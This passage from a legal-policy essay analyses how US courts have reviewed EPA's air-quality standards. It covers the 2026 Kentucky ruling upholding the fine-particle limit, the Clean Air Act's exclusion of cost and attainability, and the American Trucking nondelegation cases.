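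Other states and several health groups had joined the case to support the rule, and they kept defending it after EPA stopped. The health groups asked the judges to end the delay and decide the case. On June 26, 2026, a unanimous panel rejected the challenges and EPA's request in an opinion by Judge Douglas Ginsburg.

The D.C. Circuit put the earlier lawsuit over Wheeler's decision on hold in 2021 and has extended the hold eight times, so no court has decided whether EPA could lawfully keep the standard at 12 in 2020.

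### Changing a standard between reviews

The main legal dispute was over whether EPA could revise the standard without first completing a "thorough review". Congress wrote in 1970 that a standard "may be revised in the same manner as promulgated". In 1977 it added a requirement for a thorough review every five years, and the next sentence of the law allows the Administrator to "review and revise criteria or promulgate new standards earlier or more frequently". EPA admitted that its 2022 supplement, which covered only selected newer studies, was not a thorough review.

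The challengers argued that the last sentence changed only the timing, so an early revision would need the same thorough review as a scheduled one. Ginsburg pointed out that Congress had used "thorough" in one sentence and left it out of the next, an omission courts normally treat as deliberate. EPA already had the power to revise standards before 1977, and he found no evidence that Congress meant to restrict it. He saw the five-year rule as a way to keep standards from falling behind the science, and he reasoned that it would have the opposite effect if EPA had to reexamine all the research before acting on a few important studies.

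EPA must still complete its next full review on time, even if it revises a standard early. The last full review for particles ended in December 2020, so the next was due by the end of 2025.

In a petition to the Supreme Court, the Kentucky Attorney General objects that EPA had completed a thorough review before every earlier decision on particles and had twice abandoned attempts to reconsider the ozone standard early. The Attorney General also complains that EPA never relied on the 1970 sentence, and that a judge first suggested it at the hearing. That complaint is only partly fair, because Ginsburg quoted a response to public comments in which EPA had cited that provision as authority to revise standards.

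The states' argument about incentives is better. If a pollutant has a known threshold, an Administrator who wants to change the standard needs new evidence about where the threshold is. If it has no known threshold, the Administrator can change the standard by giving more or less weight to known uncertainties. A full review every five years slows this down. After *Kentucky*, each new Administrator can start revising the standard at once, using a selection of recent studies.

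Administrators who want a weaker standard have that freedom too. Brittany Pemberton of the law firm Bracewell (2026) noted that the ruling affects what the present EPA can do, since it had also wanted to reconsider the standard. Zeldin could therefore propose a weaker standard without a thorough review. He would still have to explain it, and the existing advice, which is unanimous, is that 12 is too high.

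### The ruling on the level

The states also accused Regan of tightening the standard to fight climate change and promote environmental justice. Their main evidence was an order in which President Biden told agencies to review many of the previous administration's decisions. Ginsburg found nothing in EPA's record to support the charge. EPA had told commenters that it was not trying to reduce greenhouse gases through the rule, and the states did not accuse CASAC, which had recommended a lower standard, of improper motives. The judges also rejected the argument about costs.

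The judges asked only whether Regan had explained the change since 2020. He had openly disagreed with Wheeler's use of the average of the averages and had given his reasons at length. As in the earlier ozone cases, EPA did not have to treat the old standard as correct.

The industry groups also complained that EPA had exaggerated the benefits of a lower standard by assuming that every area's air would otherwise be at the existing standard of 12 micrograms per cubic meter, when most areas were already cleaner. The D.C. Circuit replied that EPA may assume each area would just meet the existing standard. That assumption shows how much pollution the old standard would permit, but it is little help in predicting how much cleaner the air will get.

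The challengers did not claim that Regan had missed an important study or ignored a danger to health. He had also used a method the court had approved several times. Ginsburg added that 9 was not "the only permissible judgment on this record". When industry asked why EPA had not chosen 10, Ginsburg cited Regan's concern for people in the most polluted places and compared it with the concern for people near busy roads that the court had accepted in 2014.

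By this reasoning, the judges would very likely also have upheld 10 if Regan had chosen it and explained that he was protecting the average resident. They might well have upheld 8. No one asked them whether 9 leaves an adequate margin, because the health groups joined the case to defend the rule and did not seek a stricter one.

In earlier cases, the judges decided only that an Administrator could rationally use the method, not that it identifies a safe level. The Kentucky Attorney General says the D.C. Circuit has never struck down a decision to tighten a primary standard for inadequate evidence or reasoning. It did send back EPA's decision to keep the particle standard at 15, so an Administrator who lowers a standard to just below the lowest study average appears to face less legal risk than one who leaves it above that average.

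### At the Supreme Court and in the states

The states (No. 26-277) and a coalition of industry groups (No. 26-298) asked the Supreme Court in August 2026 to review the D.C. Circuit's ruling. The coalition includes manufacturers, chemical companies and miners (Chemnick, 2026, *Industry asks Supreme Court to scuttle Biden soot standards*). The federal government has filed a brief supporting the challengers. Four of the nine justices must vote to hear a case. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which leads the coalition, still listed its petition as pending in late November.

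In both petitions, the challengers ask the justices whether EPA needs a thorough review before revising a standard early, and whether it must consider costs when deciding to do so. They don't ask whether the evidence supports 9 or whether EPA should base standards on study averages. If they win, the standard would probably return to 12 for reasons unrelated to how much protection people need. The lawsuit over the 2020 decision could then resume, and a court might finally have to rule on Wheeler's use of 13.5.

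The legal limit is 9 for now, but EPA has not officially decided which areas fail to meet it. States had to submit their recommendations by February 2025. Health groups and a coalition of state and local governments sued EPA over the delay in April 2026, and in July a federal judge in California ordered the agency to decide by February 6, 2027. EPA is appealing that order (Lotshaw 2026, *EPA Appeals Order To Determine Soot Standard Compliance*).

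The standard already affects permits. A company that wants to build or expand a plant must show that it can meet the limit of 9 micrograms, even if it applied before the rule came out. State plans for cleaning up existing pollution will take longer, because they are due within 18 months after EPA declares that an area fails the standard. If EPA meets the judge's deadline, the last of those plans will be due around August 2028, more than four years after Regan decided that 12 micrograms did not protect public health.

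## Leaving out cost, attainability and other excluded anchors

The health evidence on ozone and fine particles gives an Administrator no obvious point at which to stop tightening the standard, but the cost of control could. Factories and power plants can usually make the first cuts in pollution cheaply, and each further cut costs more. An Administrator who could weigh cost would stop once the next cut cost more than it was worth.

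Suppose, with invented numbers, that each unit of a pollutant kills 2 people per million every year in a country of 10 million. Removing a unit saves 20 lives a year, whatever the starting level. If the government values preventing a death at $10 million, each unit removed is worth $200 million a year. Removing the first unit costs $20 million a year, and each further unit costs twice as much as the one before.

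| Cut in pollution | Extra cost per year | Value of lives saved per year | Worth making? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units to 9 | $20 million | $200 million | Yes |
| 9 to 8 | $40 million | $200 million | Yes |
| 8 to 7 | $80 million | $200 million | Yes |
| 7 to 6 | $160 million | $200 million | Yes |
| 6 to 5 | $320 million | $200 million | No |

An Administrator who compared costs with benefits would set the standard at 6 units, although nothing about the pollutant's effect on health changes at that level. The standard would also depend on technology and on the value of a life. If a new filter halved every cost, the standard would be 5. If the government valued preventing a death at $5 million instead, the standard would be 7.

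The Clean Air Act forbids EPA from choosing an air standard this way. EPA also can't consider attainability, which means whether areas can meet the standard.

### How the courts ruled out cost

The D.C. Circuit held in the 1980 lead case that economic considerations may play no part in setting an air standard. In the 1981 ozone case, *Costle*, it held that attainability is irrelevant too.

Trucking companies, other businesses and three states tried to overturn the rule against considering cost after EPA tightened the ozone and particle standards in 1997. The D.C. Circuit judges unanimously rejected their argument in *American Trucking Associations, Inc. v. U.S. E.P.A* (1999). They also refused to make EPA consider environmental damage that might follow if the standards reduced the money in a federal fund for cleaning up abandoned mines.

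The challengers also lost in the U.S. Supreme Court, in *Whitman v. American Trucking Assns., Inc.* (2001). Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the Court, found nothing about cost in section 109(b)(1). Elsewhere in the Act, Congress had explicitly told EPA to consider cost, for example when it sets limits for new factories and car engines. Scalia reasoned that Congress would have been just as explicit about the air standards, because most of the Act's first title depends on them, and would not have granted such an important power through modest words such as "adequate" and "requisite".

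The challengers' best argument was that a very strict standard could itself harm health, because it could close whole industries and workers who lose their incomes may fall ill. Scalia called this "unquestionably true". But Congress had commissioned studies of what clean air would cost before it passed the 1970 law, and it addressed the problem in another section of the law, which let EPA waive a deadline for a plant if the necessary controls weren't available and public health or welfare depended on keeping it open.

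Scalia's description of EPA's task fits a pollutant with a threshold better than it fits ozone. He wrote that EPA identifies the highest concentration public health can tolerate, lowers it to provide a margin, and sets the standard there. If harm continues down to zero, no such concentration exists. The ruling bars EPA from using cost in place of a threshold and provides no other substitute, though the Court also held that section 109(b)(1) gives EPA enough guidance to be constitutional.

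### Trying again with the word "appropriate"

In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court held that EPA had to consider cost before regulating hazardous pollutants from power plants. Congress had told EPA to regulate them if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary". Scalia, again writing for the Court, thought it irrational to impose billions of dollars in costs for a few dollars in benefits. He distinguished the air standards because section 109(b)(1) expressly requires EPA to base them on health.

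"Appropriate" also appears in section 109(d)(1), which orders the Administrator to revise the standards every five years "as may be appropriate". In *Murray* (2019), opponents of the 70 ppb ozone standard argued that *Michigan* had therefore made cost relevant. The D.C. Circuit disagreed because the same sentence requires revisions to accord with section 109(b), so whether a revision is appropriate depends on what is needed to protect health.

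The challengers in the *Kentucky* case accepted that EPA may ignore cost and attainability when choosing a standard's level, but argued that it must consider both earlier, when deciding whether to revise the standard at all. EPA came to agree with them about cost. The D.C. Circuit noted that the agency's motion didn't address the Supreme Court's 2001 decision or *Murray*, and held that considering cost at either stage would have the same forbidden effect.

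The court was right that refusing to revise a standard because of cost lets cost determine the standard. If EPA concludes that health requires a particle standard of 9 micrograms but declines to revise the old one because 9 would cost too much, the standard stays at 12.

The challengers also relied on a provision that orders CASAC to advise EPA on the economic effects of meeting the standards. The Supreme Court had explained in 2001 that, although EPA has to ignore this advice when setting the standards, it can use the information to help the states, which decide whose emissions to cut and need to know what each option costs.

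### Places that can't meet the standard

Shapiro and Burrus, in *Amicus Brief*, urge the Supreme Court to hear the *Kentucky* case partly because EPA ignored attainability. They attribute 44 percent of particle pollution nationwide to wildfires and say that dust from roads and farms accounts for most of it in some places. They argue that many areas can't possibly comply. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *U.S. Chamber Urges Supreme Court Review of EPA’s Air Rule* (2026), also calls the standard difficult to meet and says it restricts investment in infrastructure.

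In *Murray*, the D.C. Circuit answered that Congress knew some states might fail to meet the standard, and chose to let EPA relax enforcement case by case instead of weakening the standard for the whole country. States can spare the industries that would find cuts most expensive, and a company in difficulty can ask for an exemption. EPA can give an area up to ten years to comply, with two possible one-year extensions, though the deadlines for ozone are more rigid. It can also disregard some readings caused by wildfires. In 1981 Congress let EPA give steelmakers up to three more years. Cost can therefore affect who cuts pollution and how quickly, but not the level that everyone must eventually reach.

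Attainability would also be a poor anchor for a national standard, because the area with the dirtiest air would determine the limit for everyone else. The monitor with Pennsylvania's highest PM2.5 readings, near a U.S. Steel coke works, averaged 11.6 micrograms, according to The Allegheny Front's *What a court ruling on upholding a Biden-era air quality standard means* (2026). A standard that this area already met would be close to the old limit of 12, even for towns with much cleaner air.

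### Natural background

The argument about attainability is stronger for pollution that nobody in the United States can control. Some ozone forms from natural emissions, and some drifts in from abroad. EPA's *National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Ozone* (2003) put this background at about 40 ppb during daylight hours in summer. No state could reliably meet a standard below that level. But 40 ppb is far below any ozone standard EPA has set, and nothing suggests that natural ozone is safe to breathe.

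In 1997 EPA used background ozone only to help it choose between standards of 80 and 70 ppb. It argued that 70 was closer to the peaks that natural sources occasionally cause, so some areas might fail to meet that standard because of ozone they couldn't control. In 1999 the D.C. Circuit's majority was not persuaded, because any level above background is closer to it than a slightly higher level is.

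In his dissent, Tatel defended EPA with the agency's own data. Background readings ranged from 42 ppb in Olympic National Park to 75 ppb in Ouachita National Forest. Unlike a standard of 70 ppb, a standard of 80 ppb was above all of them, so any area that exceeded it would have done so because of human activity.

Tatel's argument identifies a particular place to stop, which the majority had said EPA couldn't do. But it has little to do with health, because a child with asthma reacts to 75 ppb of ozone whether it comes from trees or traffic. When the case returned to the D.C. Circuit in 2002, the judges held that the choice of 80 ppb was not arbitrary, according to ELR's *American Trucking Ass'n v. EPA*. They allowed EPA to consider how close each alternative was to peak background, although this closeness didn't by itself require a standard of 80 ppb.

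EPA can therefore use background concentrations to choose between standards that it could defend on health grounds, but they don't set a minimum. EPA has since lowered the ozone standard to 70 ppb, which is below the highest reading Tatel cited. The standard excludes each year's three worst days, which makes it easier to meet despite such readings.

### Ozone as a sunscreen

More than 90 percent of natural ozone is in the stratosphere, where it absorbs ultraviolet rays that cause skin cancer and probably cataracts. Ozone near the ground absorbs the same rays, so opponents of the 1997 ozone standard argued that cleaner air would expose people to more ultraviolet light. EPA replied that Congress had not meant it to consider this kind of benefit from pollution.

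The D.C. Circuit rejected EPA's reply in 1999. The Act requires the air quality criteria to cover "all identifiable effects" on health from a pollutant's presence in the air, and the judges read this to include beneficial effects. EPA had to determine whether ground-level ozone protects people and, if so, assess its net effect on health. The agency did not ask the Supreme Court to review this part of the decision.

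EPA must consider the extra skin cancers that a stricter ozone standard could cause, but not illness among workers who could lose their jobs because of it. The criteria cover only the effects of a pollutant's presence in the air. Ozone in the air absorbs ultraviolet light, whereas job losses result from the measures used to remove ozone.

EPA answered in 2003 and kept the standard at 80 ppb. It estimated that a fairly high level of summer ozone pollution, 65 ppb in the lowest kilometre of air, adds less than 1 percent to the total ozone overhead. A 1 percent change in total ozone changes the harmful dose of ultraviolet light by roughly 1.1 to 1.8 percent. EPA concluded that ozone pollution adds a few percent at most to the natural shielding from ultraviolet light.

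EPA also cited estimates that each 1 percent change in ultraviolet light changes the number of nonmelanoma skin cancers, which are common and usually curable, by 1.8 to 2.85 percent. Multiplying the highest figures suggests that permanently eliminating all of that ozone would cause about 5 percent more of these cancers. A tighter standard would have a smaller effect because it removes only part of the ozone. EPA distrusted simple calculations like this one because ozone near the ground varies greatly by place and hour, and people's sun exposure depends on their behavior. Animal experiments even suggested that ozone might make skin more vulnerable to ultraviolet light by depleting the skin's vitamin E.

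The agency decided that such uncertain benefits did not justify relaxing protection against demonstrated harm to the lungs. That was probably the right result, but EPA gave no weight to a benefit because the evidence was uncertain, even though it adds a margin of safety for unproven harms. Congress told EPA to be cautious about pollution, but when both more and less ozone could make people ill, that instruction doesn't show how much illness of one kind is worth accepting to prevent the other.

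### Breyer's alternative to cost

Justice Stephen Breyer agreed in 2001 that EPA can't consider cost, but for different reasons. When a regulatory law is silent or ambiguous, he would normally let an agency consider any serious harm its rule might cause. The history of the Clean Air Act persuaded him not to do so here. Senator Muskie had told the Senate that the law might require industries to do what seemed "impossible at the present time".

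Breyer thought Congress could reasonably have made that choice. In 1970 opponents warned that a required 90 percent cut in exhaust pollutants could destroy the car industry. Manufacturers then developed the catalytic converter and achieved large reductions without the predicted disaster. Nobody can reliably estimate the cost of technology that doesn't exist yet, and disputes over such estimates can delay a standard for years.

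He also explained that EPA doesn't have to reduce pollution to zero, because what counts as safe depends on context. People call football equipment safe even though it carries a level of risk they would never accept in drinking water. An Administrator may therefore consider how severe a pollutant's effects are, how many people suffer them, who those people are, how uncertain each estimate is, and how much risk of that kind the public ordinarily tolerates. She may also consider whether a rule would do more harm to health than good. A standard that required a return to preindustrial life would fail that test, since people's health was poor before industry.

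This gives an Administrator good reasons to stop above zero, but no way to decide where. Breyer also came close to readmitting cost when he wrote that EPA has enough flexibility to avoid standards "ruinous to industry", since an Administrator can hardly know that a standard would be ruinous without looking at its cost.

The states in *Kentucky* quoted Breyer for this reason. The D.C. Circuit answered that Breyer's separate opinion wasn't binding and that he had agreed with the other justices about cost.

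### Would weighing costs weaken the standards?

Supporters of open cost-benefit analysis can argue that it would make Administrators more honest. An official who set the limit at 9 micrograms would have to state what a further cut would cost and how many lives it would save, and critics could check both numbers. Regulators could also put money where it saves the most lives, a benefit Breyer recognised. But Oren warned in *Run Over by American Trucking Part I* that adding cost would complicate EPA's analysis and arguably conflict with the goal of protecting health.

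Industry groups want EPA to consider cost because they expect weaker standards, but EPA's figures for fine particles suggest that considering cost would support stricter ones. In 2024 the agency estimated that lowering the standard to 9 micrograms per cubic meter would save 4,500 lives a year and produce $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent. This average doesn't prove that a further cut would be worthwhile, since the next cut would cost more, but the cost per dollar of benefit would have to rise to 77 times the average before costs exceeded benefits. If EPA's estimates are roughly right, cost-benefit analysis supports a standard of 8 better than one of 10.

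Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz reached a similar conclusion in *Rethinking Health-Based Environmental Standards* (2014). They compared several air standards with EPA's own economic analyses and found that the agency tended to set them weaker than cost-benefit analysis would support.

These results depend on the same health studies that EPA uses to set the standards. If smoking or poverty explains many of the deaths linked to particles at low concentrations, the benefits of a further cut are smaller. Cost-benefit analysis would give EPA a rule for when to stop tightening the standards, but it would not settle the dispute about the low end of the concentration-response curve.

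The result also depends on whether EPA puts a money value on health. In a January 2026 rule on gas turbines, the agency said it would stop putting a money value on the benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles, because its earlier figures had implied too much precision. This doesn't directly affect air standards, since EPA can't weigh costs against benefits when it sets them. But if Congress or the Supreme Court allowed it to, an analysis that gave costs in dollars and left out the value of the lives saved would make almost any strict standard seem to cost more than it was worth.

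Some members of Congress have tried to change the law on attainability. In 2017 the House passed a bill that would have let the Administrator consider technological feasibility when the science supported a range of levels, but the Senate never voted on it. A 2025 House bill would similarly let the Administrator consider attainability. The Administrator would still have to start with levels that protect health, but could then choose the least strict of them because it was the easiest to meet.

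### When nobody mentions cost

Businesses challenging the 1997 standards suspected that EPA was already secretly considering cost. Scalia replied in a footnote that if they could prove this, a court should strike down the standards because the Administrator had broken the law, rather than change the law.

Such proof is hard to find, because an Administrator can usually give a health reason for any level in the range that scientists support. One hint is that EPA declined to attribute more of children's lead to sources other than air partly because doing so would have made the 1978 standard exceptionally strict, which is hard to explain as an objection if only health matters.

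In 2011 President Obama asked EPA to withdraw a plan to tighten the ozone standard before its next scheduled review. He cited the need to reduce burdens on business while the economy recovered. EPA dropped the plan, and the standard stayed at 75 ppb until 2015.

After *Kentucky*, an Administrator who gave that reason for leaving a standard alone would probably lose in court. He could instead say that the evidence of harm at lower levels was still too uncertain. Johnson gave this second reason for stopping at 75 ppb in 2008, and the D.C. Circuit accepted it.

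## Whether the law gives EPA any limit: the challenge to the 1997 standards

An Administrator who stops tightening a standard because the evidence of harm at lower levels is too uncertain could give the same reason for stopping at many other levels. In 1999 three D.C. Circuit judges held, by two votes to one, that this made EPA's use of the Clean Air Act unconstitutional in setting the 1997 standards of 80 ppb for ozone and 15 micrograms per cubic metre for fine particles. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling in 2001, and in 2002 the same three judges unanimously upheld both standards.

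The Constitution gives "all legislative powers" to Congress, and under the nondelegation doctrine Congress can't hand them to an agency. But since 1928 the Supreme Court has let agencies write binding rules as long as Congress gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Court has found only two statutes that lacked one, both in 1935. One gave no guidance, and the other gave power to regulate the whole economy with no standard more precise than "fair competition". Small businesses challenging the 1997 standards argued that EPA had read section 109(b)(1) so loosely that it no longer supplied such a principle.

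### The 1999 ruling

Judge Stephen Williams wrote this part of the D.C. Circuit's opinion, joined by Judge Douglas Ginsburg, who wrote the *Kentucky* decision 27 years later. They accepted the factors EPA used to judge a standard, which were the severity of the health effects, the number of sensitive people at risk and the certainty of the evidence, but objected that these factors don't determine where to set it. They compared this to Congress telling EPA to select "big guys" and EPA promising to consider height and weight without naming a cut-off.

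Williams examined EPA's reasoning on ozone. The agency had considered standards of 90, 80 and 70 ppb, and it rejected 90 because more people would suffer more serious effects than at 80. But its staff had found that lowering the standard from 80 to 70 would bring comparable gains. EPA's reason for choosing 80 over 90 was therefore also a reason to choose 70 over 80, and for a nonthreshold pollutant an Administrator could repeat the argument all the way down to zero.

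EPA rejected 70 mainly because the effects at lower levels are milder or less certain. Williams replied that lower exposure always carries less risk. He thought EPA could have used the same reason to leave pollution just below the level of London's "Killer Fog" of 1952, when particles reached 2,500 micrograms per cubic metre and about 4,000 more people than usual died in a week. Uncertainty could justify a stopping point only if EPA had a principle for deciding how much uncertainty was too much.

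Williams's argument about zero is stronger than his argument about London. An Administrator who allowed pollution like London's on the grounds that the harm was uncertain would lose under ordinary arbitrary-and-capricious review, because thousands of people died there in a week. Evidence is much less help in ruling out a very strict standard, because some harm remains possible at every level above zero.

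EPA also relied on CASAC, none of whose members wanted an ozone standard below 80 parts per billion. Williams answered that the committee had given no specific reasons, and that scientists can't settle whether Congress has lawfully delegated its power. The agency cited earlier decisions, including the 1980 case on the standards for lead, that had let it make a "policy judgment" where the science was uncertain. Williams agreed with those decisions, but nobody had raised the nondelegation doctrine in them.

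### The principles Williams suggested

The majority left section 109(b)(1) in force and sent the standards back to EPA so that the agency could find a principle in the Act and bind itself to it. Williams reasoned that an agency with a binding rule is less likely to act arbitrarily, and that judges can check its decisions against the rule. He conceded that this approach would not serve another purpose of the nondelegation doctrine, which is to make Congress decide important questions itself.

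Williams then considered what principle could limit EPA's discretion. Earlier decisions ruled out cost-benefit analysis. Eliminating all risk would be definite enough, but it would require a standard of zero, which no party wanted. Even giving up industry wouldn't achieve zero, because almost anything that burns gives off particles. Williams cited a World Bank estimate that 4 million infants and children a year died of respiratory infections, to which smoke from wood, straw and dung fires contributes. Another possible principle was that EPA should act only on harms that were more probable than not, but applying the same threshold to every harm would make little sense. A small chance of thousands of deaths deserves more attention than a large chance that a few people will be briefly short of breath.

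His most developed idea was a common unit of harm combining severity, probability and the number of people affected. His model was Oregon's health plan for the poor, which ranked treatments by how many years of healthy life they added for their cost, although EPA would have to leave out the cost.

The federal health department had twice made Oregon revise its plan because the plan undervalued the lives of disabled people. Williams suggested that EPA could avoid this problem by measuring how far pollution leaves a person from full health. If full health is 100 and pollution takes someone with asthma from 80 to 70, the harm would count as 30 instead of 10.

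A unit of harm would make EPA more consistent, but it wouldn't determine a standard. If ozone caused 900 units of harm per million people at 90 ppb, 600 at 80 and 400 at 70, the Administrator could compare the three levels precisely but would still have to decide whether 600 units was too many. Once she had accepted 600 for ozone, she would struggle to defend a particle standard that allowed 2,000. The scale would therefore limit her later decisions but not the first, and Williams had demanded a cut-off for that kind of decision.

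His last suggestion was that EPA could tell Congress it had found no principle for setting the standards and ask Congress to enact them as law. This would have left the choice to Congress, as the doctrine requires. But if EPA had to do this at every review, no standard could change without a vote in both houses.

### Tatel's dissent

Tatel accused the majority of ignoring half a century of Supreme Court decisions. The justices had let agencies license broadcasters in the "public interest", set "just and reasonable" prices for natural gas, and recover "excessive profits" from military contractors. None of those laws specified how much was too much. He thought section 109(b)(1) limited the agency more than any of them did, because EPA must base its standards on published science and set them at the level health requires, whether or not that level seems reasonable or appropriate.

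He also thought EPA had shown discipline in practice by staying within the ranges CASAC recommended. It had set the fine-particle standard just below the lowest average concentration in the studies that found a statistically significant link with illness or death. If EPA had chosen the wrong studies or misread them, a court could correct that under arbitrary-and-capricious review, without invoking the Constitution.

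Tatel added that states, not EPA, decide which businesses must cut pollution. States that disliked the standards could turn to their members of Congress, some of whom had already introduced bills to suspend the standards.

Tatel made the stronger argument about precedent. His account of the particle standard shows that EPA based the standard on a method, but Congress hadn't required that method, so a later Administrator could replace it. Wheeler did so in 2020, when he used the average of the study averages instead of the lowest one.

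### The request for a rehearing

In June 1999 EPA asked the panel to reconsider and the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its lawyers now argued that section 109(b)(1) contained the principle that a standard must be "neither more nor less stringent than necessary". They also claimed that EPA had applied a more specific rule to each pollutant. For particles, it had relied on evidence that met the usual 95 percent level of statistical confidence. For ozone, it had acted on effects that were more than transient.

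In *Am. Trucking Ass'n. v. U.S. Envtl. Protection Agency* (1999), the D.C. Circuit majority pointed out that EPA had asserted in its earlier briefs that the Act contained a principle, without saying what the principle was. EPA had also never said that it couldn't rely on weaker evidence or milder effects next time. The majority declined to decide whether the new principle was good enough until EPA had used it to set a standard.

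Williams and Ginsburg, who formed the majority, wouldn't choose a principle themselves because they thought the choice belonged to EPA. In the benzene case of 1980, the Supreme Court had read a requirement of "significant" risk into the workplace safety law. But since *Chevron* in 1984, courts had deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law.

EPA (1999) reported that five of the nine judges who voted on its request to the full court wanted to rehear the constitutional question. That was one short of the six needed, because the rules require a majority of all eleven active judges. Three judges wrote that the panel had stripped the agency of much of its ability to carry out the Clean Air Act.

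Commentators disagreed about how much the ruling had changed. Oren thought fears of a revived nondelegation doctrine were overstated. *Comment on American Trucking Associations, et al., v. EPA* (1999), published by the Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers, denied that the panel's use of the doctrine was radical and predicted that clearer principles would improve regulation. A Supreme Court brief in *Browner v. American Trucking Associations, Inc* (2000) asked the justices to go further than the panel and hold section 109(b)(1) itself unconstitutional for nonthreshold pollutants.

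### Why an agency can't cure the problem itself

All nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court voted to reverse the delegation ruling, and seven agreed on the reasons, which Scalia set out. The Court first rejected the panel's remedy. Scalia wrote that if Congress has given an agency too much power, the agency can't solve the problem by promising to use only part of it, because choosing which part to use is itself lawmaking. He called the idea of such a cure "internally contradictory".

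His objection applies to any principle EPA might have found for itself, as Williams had asked it to do. If the agency had adopted a unit of harm and capped the harm from ozone at 600 units, an appointed official would have chosen that number. The choice might have made EPA more predictable, but it would not have given Congress any more say.

The Court therefore had to judge section 109(b)(1) as Congress wrote it. Scalia accepted the government's reading that EPA must set uniform national standards for a limited set of pollutants, base them on the latest science, and choose the level "requisite" to protect public health, meaning sufficient but not more than necessary. He found these limits strikingly similar to those in a drug law the Court had upheld in 1991. That law let the Attorney General control a new drug if doing so was "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety".

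Scalia also compared section 109(b)(1) with the workplace safety law in the benzene case. In 1980, Justice William Rehnquist was the only justice who thought that law was an unconstitutional delegation. Scalia wrote that even Rehnquist would have upheld it if, like section 109(b)(1), it had not allowed regulators to consider cost. The ban on considering cost therefore helped to save section 109(b)(1), because an official who may weigh fewer factors has less discretion. But the ban also takes away an Administrator's most obvious reason to stop tightening a standard, and it doesn't help her choose between two standards that she could defend on health grounds.

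### Why Congress may leave the degree to EPA

Scalia agreed that Congress must give more guidance when it grants more power. Congress can let EPA define "country elevators", grain stores exempt from one set of rules, without any direction, but it must give "substantial guidance" on air standards, which affect the entire economy. Even so, the Court had never required Congress to specify how much harm is too much. In the 1991 drug case, it did not require the law to say how imminent a hazard had to be, and a wartime law had let officials recover "excess profits" without defining how much profit was excessive. Ozone and particles have no threshold, so EPA must make judgments of degree, but this was therefore not enough to make the delegation unconstitutional.

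The word "requisite" rules out standards that are too strict as well as those that are too lax. But without a threshold, whether a standard is stricter than necessary depends on how much harm is acceptable, and Congress hasn't said how much that is.

The best reading of the 2001 decision is that Congress need not fix a definite level for EPA to follow. If Scalia had thought that "requisite" fixed one, he wouldn't have needed to explain why Congress may leave judgments of degree to an agency.

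The word still requires EPA to explain why a stricter standard isn't necessary. The agency can't defend a standard just by showing that it reduces harm, because a stricter one would reduce harm further. EPA's lawyers had offered almost the same principle on rehearing in 1999, but the panel wanted to see EPA apply it before deciding whether it was enough. The justices were satisfied with the wording of the statute.

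### Thomas and Stevens on whether EPA makes law

Justice Clarence Thomas joined Scalia's opinion but wrote separately to question the test. He pointed out that the Constitution never mentions intelligible principles and gives all legislative power to Congress. He thought some decisions might be too important for an agency to make, however clear the principle guiding it. Nobody had asked the Court to reconsider its precedents, but he was willing to do so in a future case.

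Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by Justice David Souter, agreed with the result but thought the Court should admit that EPA exercises legislative power. If Congress had written the ozone standard, everyone would call it legislation, and he saw no reason to use another name when an agency writes the same rule. He thought the Constitution lets Congress delegate that power with adequate limits.

Both opinions are stronger when a pollutant has no threshold. An official looking for the level at which a pollutant becomes harmful can say she is finding a fact, but without such a level she must decide how many people may fall ill, which is much closer to legislating. Stevens accepted that openly, while Thomas worried that the Constitution might forbid it.

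### The 2002 ruling

The Supreme Court sent the case back to the D.C. Circuit to decide the remaining challenges. Businesses and states argued that they had already won, because Williams had written that EPA's reasons didn't show that any particular level was "requisite", which they said made the standards unlawful.

Tatel, writing for all three judges in the D.C. Circuit's *American Trucking Associations, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2002), rejected this argument. In 1999 the panel had considered whether the Act, or EPA's reading of it, limited the agency's discretion. The question in 2002 was whether EPA had used its discretion reasonably, which the panel had not considered in 1999.

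The challengers next argued that EPA couldn't know what was requisite without identifying a safe level, which the agency had denied it had to do before adding a margin. Tatel answered that EPA had only declined to treat these as two separate steps, and that by setting the standards it had shown it had reached a conclusion about what was safe. This reasoning is nearly circular, because the challengers wanted to know why EPA considered 15 micrograms safe, and its choice of 15 doesn't explain that.

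Tatel's better argument is that if EPA had to measure a pollutant's risks precisely before setting a standard, it would have to leave the pollutant unregulated until it understood every danger, and Congress required a margin of safety because it wanted the agency to act before then. He also relied on a 1990 decision in which the D.C. Circuit refused to make EPA state how much risk it considers acceptable each time it sets a standard. The agency must describe in words the test it applied and give sound reasons, but it doesn't have to identify a level at which the remaining risk is negligible.

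An Administrator can state how much risk she accepts without knowing exactly how large the risk is. EPA did so for lead in 2008, when it chose 2 IQ points as the loss it would accept, although its estimate of the effect of lead in the air was uncertain. The 2002 ruling allows her not to state how much risk she accepts, which makes it harder for critics to compare standards.

### How the judges applied this to particles

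EPA had asked for comments on annual particle standards from 12 to 20 micrograms per cubic metre. It described 12 as "maximally precautionary". A standard of 20 would have suited someone who thought researchers had not yet shown harm below the old limits.

Average concentrations were 16 to 21 micrograms in studies with statistically significant results and 11 to 30 in studies that came close to significance. EPA gave most weight to the significant results and chose 15, just below the lowest of their averages. It acknowledged that lower levels could be harmful but considered the evidence highly uncertain. It also thought that particles might have a threshold, in which case a stricter standard might not improve anyone's health.

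Tatel wrote that the studies didn't require a standard of exactly 15, but he had no basis for calling that choice unreasonable. If EPA had included nearly significant results as well as significant ones, the same method would have produced a standard a little below 11 instead of 15. The judges didn't ask whether Congress preferred one group of results to the other, because the Supreme Court's decision had made that unnecessary.

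Environmental groups challenged the daily particle standard, which EPA had set at 65 micrograms after proposing 50. They also objected that it ignored the worst 2 percent of days, about seven a year. The judges noticed a tension between EPA's aim of protecting people from short peaks and its lack of evidence that such peaks add to the risk in places that meet the annual standard.

No party had challenged the standard on that ground, but the judges searched the record and put together an explanation themselves. They reasoned that a daily limit guards against disasters like the London fog, and that excusing a few days of unusual weather lets states plan for ordinary conditions. They saw no reason to question seven excused days "rather than, for example, four or ten". Williams and Ginsburg, who in 1999 had insisted that EPA explain how much pollution was too much, agreed without writing separately.

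### How the judges applied this to ozone

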